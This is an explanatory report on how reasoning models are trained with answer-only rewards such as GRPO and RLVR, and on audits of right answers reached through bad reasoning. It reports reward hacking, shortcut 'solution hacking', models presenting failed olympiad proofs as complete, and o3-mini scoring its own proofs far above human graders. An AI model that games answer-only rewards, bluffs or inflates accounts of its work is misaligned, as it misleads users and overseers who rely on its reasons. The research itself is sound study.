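# Rewarding justified decisions with chain-of-thought reasoning

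## Chain-of-thought reasoning and how models are trained to do it

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the practice of having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer. For example, a model asked to split a restaurant bill might list the dishes, add up their prices, and divide the total before giving a figure. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace. Developers now train most leading models to write traces for hard questions, and a single trace can be tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

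The usual training method checks the final answer and reinforces the whole response when the answer is right. This method has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and the sciences, but it does not score the reasoning separately. That matters when someone wants to rely on the reasons as well as the answer. How to score both the decision and its justification is an open problem. The competing proposals are all arguments for changing or keeping the same basic training procedure, so the report describes that procedure first.

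### Why writing steps can help

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run takes roughly the same amount of computation, however hard the question is. A model that must answer in its first token therefore has only one run to work out the answer. If it first writes a trace of intermediate steps, it gets another run for every token, and anything it has written, such as a subtotal, becomes input for later runs.

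Researchers had already trained models on worked solutions, but good ones are expensive to collect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt could be enough to get a model to write out its reasoning. The paper used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. These examples usually give only the question and the answer, but Wei and colleagues added the working. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer notes that two cans make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

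The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight worked examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. At the time, only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps.

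Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computing time alone explained the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. They prompted the model to write a row of dots in place of the steps, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters, and accuracy stayed about where it was without any steps. Accuracy was also about the same when the examples put the reasoning after the answer, which counts against the idea that the steps merely help the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation, without the sentences around it, helped little on GSM8K. For these models, then, the content of the steps mattered, and the steps had to come before the answer. The experiments involved prompting only, and a model trained to make use of dots might behave differently. They also compare averages, so they cannot show how much any one answer depended on the steps written before it.

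### From prompts to training on successful traces

Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the whole text back with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no solved examples. It raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%. There was no such gain on commonsense questions, and accuracy on one set fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One fixed sentence carries no information about how to solve a word problem, so the prompt must have elicited an ability the model already had.

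Both methods took one response per question and always chose the most likely next token, so an early mistake could make the rest of the response wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead chose tokens partly at random, collected many responses to each question, and took a majority vote over their final answers. With 40 responses per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The idea is that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to end in different wrong answers. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. The vote counts only final answers, so a response with nonsensical steps has as much weight as a careful one that reaches the same answer.

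Prompting and voting leave the model unchanged, whereas *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains the model on its own successful traces. The model gets a handful of worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for each of thousands of questions. A program discards every response with a wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the remaining responses, training it further to imitate them, and repeat the process with the improved model.

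The filter relies on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that traces leading to right answers are of better quality than traces leading to wrong ones. Some evidence supported this. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had reached the right answer on GSM8K and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct, while two had reached it by coincidence. But GSM8K problems have numerical answers, which faulty reasoning seldom gets right by chance, and it is more likely to do so on a question with five options.

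STaR also included a step called rationalization for questions the model kept getting wrong. The researchers gave the model the correct option and had it write an argument for it, then removed the hint and trained on the argument as if the model had found it unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, STaR brought a model of 6 billion parameters to 72.5%, which was 12.5 points above the same model trained to answer directly and close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues also noted that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Later systems used this kind of reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

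### Reasoning models and the rewards that train them

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, the response receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, but it did not disclose most of the method. Models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer are called reasoning models.

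A grader is any program or model that scores an answer or a trace. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps of the trace. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes them by where the score is placed in the text. Under an outcome reward, every token receives zero except the last, which receives the score for the entire response. Under a process reward, there is a score at the end of each step. Because an outcome reward is one number for what may be thousands of tokens, it doesn't show which of them contributed to the score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

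Any grader is open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the grader's designers did not intend. For instance, if a grader favours long responses, training against it will tend to produce long responses, whether or not they are better.

Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgments to predict which response people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks the final answer and returns the result as the reward. It used this method for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Others had already done the same for mathematics alone, but *Tulu 3* introduced the name that became common, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

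*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how to build two reasoning models. R1 was the finished product. R1-Zero was closer to an experiment in how far training could go with little more than a check on the answer, and it shows most clearly how RLVR works.

### One training step

DeepSeek started from a model of 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue web pages and e-books. Each training step began with 32 questions with known answers, set in a short template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model then wrote 16 responses to each question, 512 in all, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 later in training. Because the sampling is partly random, the 16 responses to a question differ, and usually some reach the right answer while others do not.

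A program then checked the answers. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final result with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. Responses that followed the template earned a separate reward of equal weight. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning, and it used no learned reward model at this stage because it had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It also left mathematical proofs out of the questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

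The rewards then go into the update. DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the responses to one question with each other. If a group holds G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, then response i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the update makes the tokens of that response more probable, a negative one that it makes them less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

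Suppose that a model has written four responses to the cafeteria question, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The responses in this table are invented:

| Steps in the response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
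|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 23 − 20 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| none | 27 | 0 | −1 |

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. The second response in the table contains two errors that cancel out, and training reinforces them as strongly as the correct arithmetic in the first. In the third response, training discourages the true statement that 23 + 6 = 29 as strongly as the error that follows it. The quality of the steps makes no difference within a single group, but these effects partly even out over many questions, because a model that often writes 23 − 20 = 4 will mostly get wrong answers.

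If only one response in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the formula gives the correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct response therefore counts for more when correct responses are rare. If all four responses are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal, so the useful questions are those the model gets right only some of the time.

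GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them over 16 updates, so by the later updates the model had changed from the version that generated them. GRPO therefore computes a ratio ρ, the probability of the text under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it, and maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once ρ for a good response passes the upper bound, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

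GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO) by removing the need for a second network. PPO usually trains a value model alongside the main one to predict, from a partial response, how much reward the rest will bring. The value model takes up memory, since it is often about as large as the main model. Prediction is also hard for long traces because, as *DeepSeek-R1* observes, the main model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because the other responses in the group are the only baseline for judging each one.

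### What the training produced

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over many responses raised it to 86.7%. The traces grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. R1-Zero also began to check earlier steps and change its approach, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not prompted it to do any of this. Responses that correct their own mistakes reach the right answer more often, so rewarding right answers reinforced self-correction.

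It is less clear how much of this was new ability. *DeepSeekMath* tested a model of 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the majority vote across many samples more accurate, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. This suggests that training made good answers more frequent among those the model could already produce. The result comes from one small model in 2024 and may not carry over to longer training on harder questions. But DeepSeek later gave a similar explanation, that pretraining had given the model plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

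R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 the company therefore used a longer recipe:

1. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. The company fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand such examples.
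2. It ran GRPO again with rule-based rewards, and added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.
3. It had the resulting model write many responses, kept the best, mixed in material that had nothing to do with reasoning, and fine-tuned on the whole. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts this set at about 800,000 samples.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with answer checks for the reasoning questions and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

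In DeepSeek's own tests, the language reward, which made the reasoning more readable, slightly lowered performance. The model from the first step scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that first set of examples. Reinforcement learning in the second step brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. In the last round, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps with that signal could lead to reward hacking.

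The approach soon became the norm. OpenAI called GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, its last model without chain-of-thought reasoning, and GPT-5 came with a router that chooses a model based on the request's difficulty. Researchers have since refined nearly every part of the training step. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts the follow-up work on GRPO into changes to the optimization, such as better stability, and changes to the sampling, such as filtering prompts and reusing informative responses. It also proposes placing a weaker, frozen model inside the sampled responses, so that the stronger model learns to reason in a way its partner can work with. Other developers have changed how the reasoning is organized. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6, released that April, among up to 300, so the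 reasoning behind one result can be spread over many traces. The basic reward has changed less. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still presents GRPO with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other.

### What people do with the traces

Some uses of a reasoning trace require only that it lead to a good answer. Majority voting, for example, uses traces to produce a spread of answers and then picks the most common one, so nobody has to read the traces.

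The quality of the written reasoning matters more when it is used to train smaller models. In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a small model, called the student, on the output of a large one. DeepSeek distilled R1 this way and released students of several sizes, including 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Because a student imitates the trace token by token, it learns the faulty steps along with the sound ones. Distillation has also overturned the 2022 finding that only very large models benefit from written steps.

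Studies disagree on whether distillation beats reinforcement learning for small models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects the evidence in favour of distillation. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning, and Mistral found a smaller advantage for distillation, 60.71 against 58.91. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite. Reinforcement learning improved base models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters more than distillation did, and the result held at 32 billion for a model trained with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. Another 32-billion model, trained on the questions used for the 7-billion ones, did poorly, possibly because those questions were too easy for it. That explanation fits how GRPO works, since a question that every response gets right gives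 no training signal. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions and algorithm, and neither method seems better in general.

Traces also explain answers to users, either directly or through a summary, and their style can mislead. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek had its early examples rewritten in the first person after finding that users preferred it. The company concedes that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". For the written solutions that accompany the traces, it instructed a second model to follow the given reasoning and add no new steps. A summary written this way can still repeat any errors in the trace.

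Finally, overseers read traces to find out what a model is doing. These overseers may be a developer's staff, outside evaluators, or other models that scan the text for signs of cheating or harmful intent. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and added that the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Developers decide separately whether to read traces and whether to score them, and their choices vary. In R1's last round of training, the helpfulness grader saw only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, whereas the safety grader scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Some developers keep the trace out of the reward entirely because they fear that a model trained to write acceptable reasoning will stop writing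 informative reasoning.

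## When a right decision comes with bad reasoning

Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer is meant to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but good reasoning has more than one property. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. A response can reach a sound conclusion without such steps, or write such steps and then conclude something else.

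### One insurance claim, four responses

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to decide claims. The policy has two conditions: the customer must file within 30 days, and the damage must exceed $500. If a claim meets both, the insurer pays. One customer filed on day 20 for $800 in damage, so the right decision is to pay. The table gives four responses the model might write.

| Response | Reasoning | Decision | Answer correct | Steps valid | Answer supported |
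|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 20 is within the 30-day limit, and $800 is more than $500. | Pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | $800 is more than $500, and the insurer can ignore the deadline. | Pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Day 20 is within the 30-day limit, and $800 is more than $500. | Deny | No | Yes | No |
| D | The policy sets a 14-day limit, and day 20 is past it. | Deny | No | No | Yes |

The last three columns are properties a grader could score. The answer is correct if it matches the right decision. The steps are valid if each one is true or follows from what came before. The answer has support if it follows from the trace, even if the trace contains errors. C passes on validity because both its steps are true. Its denial is wrong, but the decision counts as the answer, not as a step. D passes on support because its denial would follow from a 14-day limit if the policy had one.

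Only A is a justified decision, meaning a correct answer with valid steps that support it. No single column identifies A, because a reward for correct answers also goes to B, a reward for valid steps also goes to C, and a reward for supported answers goes to every case except C.

In this table, only A has both a correct answer and valid steps. But the model could also write that $800 is more than $500, leave out the deadline, and pay. That response contains no false statement and its decision is right, yet the reasoning doesn't establish that the insurer should pay. Only checking whether the reasoning supports the decision would catch the omission. Where an answer key exists, it is still worth using, because graders of reasoning make mistakes and comparing an answer with a key takes little work. In principle, a grader that made no mistakes could do without the key, since an answer that follows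 from true steps must be true.

Response B shows why the reasons behind a correct decision matter. A and B reach the same decision on this claim, but if the customer had filed on day 40, A's reasoning would correctly lead to a denial, while B's would still lead to a payment.

The table has no column for faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer, because the text alone cannot show it. The model might pay every claim under $1,000 and write the same two checks in A because explanations usually look like that. B could be a faithful account of a model that ignores deadlines. To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

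### How the standard changes the count

Training that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish Response B from a well-reasoned response with the same answer. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted how often such responses came up in one training run. The run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images, some of them mathematical. A larger model compared each response with a full worked solution instead of just the final answer. Of about 230,000 responses, 20,600 (8.9%) had the right answer but reasoning that both this grader and a second, still larger model rejected. These were roughly 15% of the responses with right answers.

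In one such case, the model correctly counted four horses in a photograph, but it had missed one on the left and invented another half hidden behind a fence on the right. People read 1,000 responses that the two models had rejected in this way and confirmed a flaw in 95.8% of them, so there were few false alarms. Nobody read the accepted responses, so the number of missed flaws is unknown.

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sets of traces that contained different shares of flawed reasoning. As the share of flawed traces rose from zero to 30%, the score on We-Math, a test of visual mathematics, fell from 63.05 to 61.29. The score on a test of reading high-resolution images hardly changed. Training on flawed reasoning seems to reduce later accuracy, at least in mathematics, but the effect in this experiment was small.

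*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports far higher rates of bad reasoning, based on 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the paper's quality scale. On GSM8K, the range was 44% to 63%, whereas Wei and colleagues faulted only two of their 50 traces from the same benchmark.

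The models differ, but much of this gap probably comes from how the reasoning was judged. Wei and colleagues checked whether a trace was logically and mathematically correct, whereas a trace may also fall below a cutoff on a quality scale because of smaller faults. Long traces have more places where such faults can occur. A percentage of "flawed reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a flaw.

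### Lucky answers on problems that are too hard

The most extreme figure comes from Deng (2026), *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, which is mainly about a new training method. Deng compared four small models, one of them trained with this method, on 90 problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions. Each model attempted each problem 4,096 times. Deng then audited 174 right answers from the model trained with the new method, on 25 problems that at least one of the others never solved, and 65 right answers from the other models, on 8 problems that that model never solved.

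Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, read all 239 without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 228, and Deng settled the remaining 11 with a further run of Claude and a manual review. In the final classification, 231 (96.7%) depended on a serious error, six were rigorous, and two were mostly sound.

One problem is to find the probability that two players each collect two coins before a third player gets any. The right answer is 7/54. In one response the model added 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and got 7/18, although the sum is 2/9. It then multiplied 7/18 by 1/27 and got 7/54, although the product is 7/486. An answer check gives this response full marks.

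An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses at a problem would produce about four right answers on average. The new model had 74 right answers on one of the 25 problems and 100 across the other 24, which is also about four each. Models don't guess evenly across the range, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but chance could account for most of these answers. The 96.7% therefore describes small models on problems at or beyond the limit of their ability, not how often right answers in general have bad reasoning.

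Bad reasoning behind a right decision matters for training because GRPO reinforces a right answer most strongly when right answers are rare. If a question is far too hard for the model, the single right answer in a group is quite likely to be lucky.

### Shortcuts on frontier science questions

Larger models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but they have other ways to reach an answer without justifying it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions in which the model uses a search, a guess or something recalled from memory in place of the step the problem is meant to test. They call this "solution hacking".

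One chemistry question, for example, asked which thallium salt is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fits, and answered. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. As in the insurance response that leaves out the deadline, every statement is true and the answer is right, but the reasoning doesn't establish that answer.

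The main test covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) then judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer. These are the results for six of the eleven:

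| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, but Kimi K3 leads once solutions that used shortcuts are excluded. Gemini's figure is probably a little low compared with the others because no model judged its own work. A solution by one of the three judges therefore needed agreement from both of the others, which is harder to get than two votes out of three.

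Shortcuts were also much more common on hard problems. The judges flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The low rate on textbook problems is some evidence that the judges weren't flagging at random.

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, and the judges agreed with them 75.4% of the time. The judges flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had cleared and missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found. Ren and colleagues conclude that their measured shortcut rates are lower bounds, but these two error rates alone don't prove it. The sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, and about a third of the sample turned out to be shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, false alarms inflate the measured rate more. A separate estimate that corrects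 for the sampling supports the conclusion, raising the rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to about 38% in chemistry. However, it covers only three models and relies on an earlier version of the method with a single judge.

An answer reached by a shortcut in this sense can still be justified. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because they expected the model to use number theory instead of searching. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the check is conclusive and the reasoning justifies the answer. Their definition suits a benchmark meant to measure a particular skill, but someone who only wants to rely on the answer could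 accept some of the solutions they reject.

An ordinary check for errors cannot replace the audit by Ren and colleagues. They ran a step checker, a model that looks only for mistakes in individual steps, on 226 solutions with right answers. It passed 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts as free of errors and found errors in 53.0% of those without shortcuts. If the checker was right about those errors, even solutions that properly derive their answers often fail a strict requirement that every step be valid.

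They also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. The strictest prompt had three of the models name their method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if any key step was a guess. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the drop in accuracy came from losing answers that relied on shortcuts, but the models also gave fewer right answers without shortcuts.

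Ren and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause, because guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts. They have not tested this with a training experiment, and the trend across model versions is mixed. On a common set of problems, the rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell to 20.4% with version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8.

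### When the answer is a proof

In these audits, models could earn credit without a sound argument. They can't on proof problems, because graders mark the argument itself. This made a large difference in 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), mostly within hours of the problems' release. Four people with national olympiad experience graded the written solutions, with two graders for each problem and a maximum total score of 42 points.

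The best model, a May update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. The original R1 was one of those seven, although it had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, where only the final number counts. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the gap isn't due only to having to write proofs.

The models almost always presented their failed proofs as complete, which worried Petrov and colleagues most. The models skipped crucial steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general. One error looked just like response C. On a problem whose answer is all even numbers, the model QwQ worked out that every even number satisfies the condition but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single value in a marked box.

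Human grading was important here. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the same proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own work an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

These scores are now out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the group behind the USAMO study had retired its olympiad tests by 2026, partly because models had nearly saturated them. An earlier abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The grading had also changed. LLM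 Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes two model judges that apply a human rubric, with the lower score counting. But the rise from 30% to 98% is too large for any plausible grading error to explain.

The same model, GPT-5.5, took a shortcut in 21% of its right answers on hard science questions. The questions were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But they would be consistent if the model can write a rigorous argument when the task requires one and still takes shortcuts when only the answer seems to matter.

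Bluffing has declined too, though not everywhere. Dekoninck and colleagues now ask models to try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a judge only has to check whether the model claims one and doesn't need to follow the mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 39.8% and 54.2% on three monthly editions of the test, below the 66.7% that a model would score by declining every time.

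## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Audits have repeatedly found right answers accompanied by bad reasoning, yet the standard training reward still depends only on the answer. There are two main arguments for this. First, answers are easy to check and hard to fake, whereas a score for reasoning has to come from a grader that the model can learn to exploit. Second, sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding right answers also strengthens sound reasoning, without anyone having to define or measure it.

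### Why DeepSeek chose rules over learned graders

The first argument comes largely from experience. When DeepSeek trained R1, it ruled out learned reward models for all reasoning tasks, including models that scored individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that these models are susceptible to reward hacking and need retraining, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the rest of the process. A rule that compares two numbers needs no retraining and is much harder to exploit, although answer-checking programs make mistakes too.

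DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. People's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, habits that R1-Zero developed without being shown examples. Under an outcome reward, a response that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer gets full marks. A grader that penalized every mistake would score it lower.

Rewarding only the final answer depends on questions that are hard to answer correctly by accident. DeepSeek worked to ensure this for programming problems whose official tests were not public. It had a model write candidate tests, then discarded those that gave wrong results on correct programs and kept those that caught faulty ones. But its training data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, which are much easier to guess. For tasks such as writing,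 where there is no reliable rule for judging the answer, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only a little reinforcement learning. It regards such tasks as an open problem for the method.

### A theorem about average rewards

The second argument has a mathematical form. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO with an outcome reward favours sound traces on average. They count a trace as sound if its reasoning is accurate and complete. For any one question, let

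- p be the share of the model's traces that are sound,
- α be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and
- β be the chance that a flawed trace does.

The proof assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues expect because pretraining has already taught the model a good deal of knowledge and logic. It also assumes that the group of responses contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough to give a stable mean and standard deviation.

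The derivation then takes four steps:

1. With rewards of 1 and 0, a sound trace earns α on average and a flawed trace earns β.
2. The mean reward of the group is μ = pα + (1 − p)β.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation σ. The expected advantage is therefore (α − μ)/σ for a sound trace and (β − μ)/σ for a flawed one.
4. Substituting the formula for μ turns these into (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and −p(α − β)/σ.

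Since α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative. The update therefore makes sound traces more likely and flawed traces less likely on average, even though the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

Suppose 40% of traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward μ is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), or about 0.50. The expected advantage is about +0.72 for sound traces and −0.48 for flawed ones.

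The proof's algebra applies to any property that makes a right answer more likely, not just soundness. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer: long traces reach right answers more often than short ones. It also applies to shortcuts on any question where guessing and checking succeeds more often than attempting a full derivation.

### The flawed traces that still earn the reward

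The theorem is about averages, but training reinforces individual responses. In the example, every right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.54)/0.50, or about +0.92, whether the trace behind it is sound or flawed. The average advantage for flawed traces is negative only because 70% of them end in wrong answers, which get about −1.08. Of all the traces, 36% are sound and rewarded and 18% are flawed and rewarded, so a third of the rewarded traces are flawed.

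That share depends heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. An insurer's decision to pay or deny has only two possible outcomes, so a flawed trace may still reach the right answer about half the time. In the table, p is still 0.4, α is still 0.9, and the answer from a flawed trace is assumed to be a random guess.

| Possible answers | β | Mean reward | Flawed share of rewarded traces |
|---|---|---|---|
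| 2 (pay or deny) | 0.5 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 17% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.2% |

The share of rewarded traces that are flawed also rises when sound traces are rare. If only 1% of traces are sound and flawed ones are right 5% of the time, that share is about 85%. The theorem still holds on average, but only about 15% of groups of 16 responses would contain a sound trace. In the other groups, any reasoning that training could reinforce would be flawed.

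The theorem also doesn't determine how far p will rise. Suppose training scaled up the probability of every right response by the same factor until no wrong ones were left. In the original example, p would rise from 0.4 to two thirds and stop there, since no training signal would remain. It can rise further only if the model carries over what it learns from one question to another. This is plausible, since a sound method works on far more questions than a lucky mistake does.

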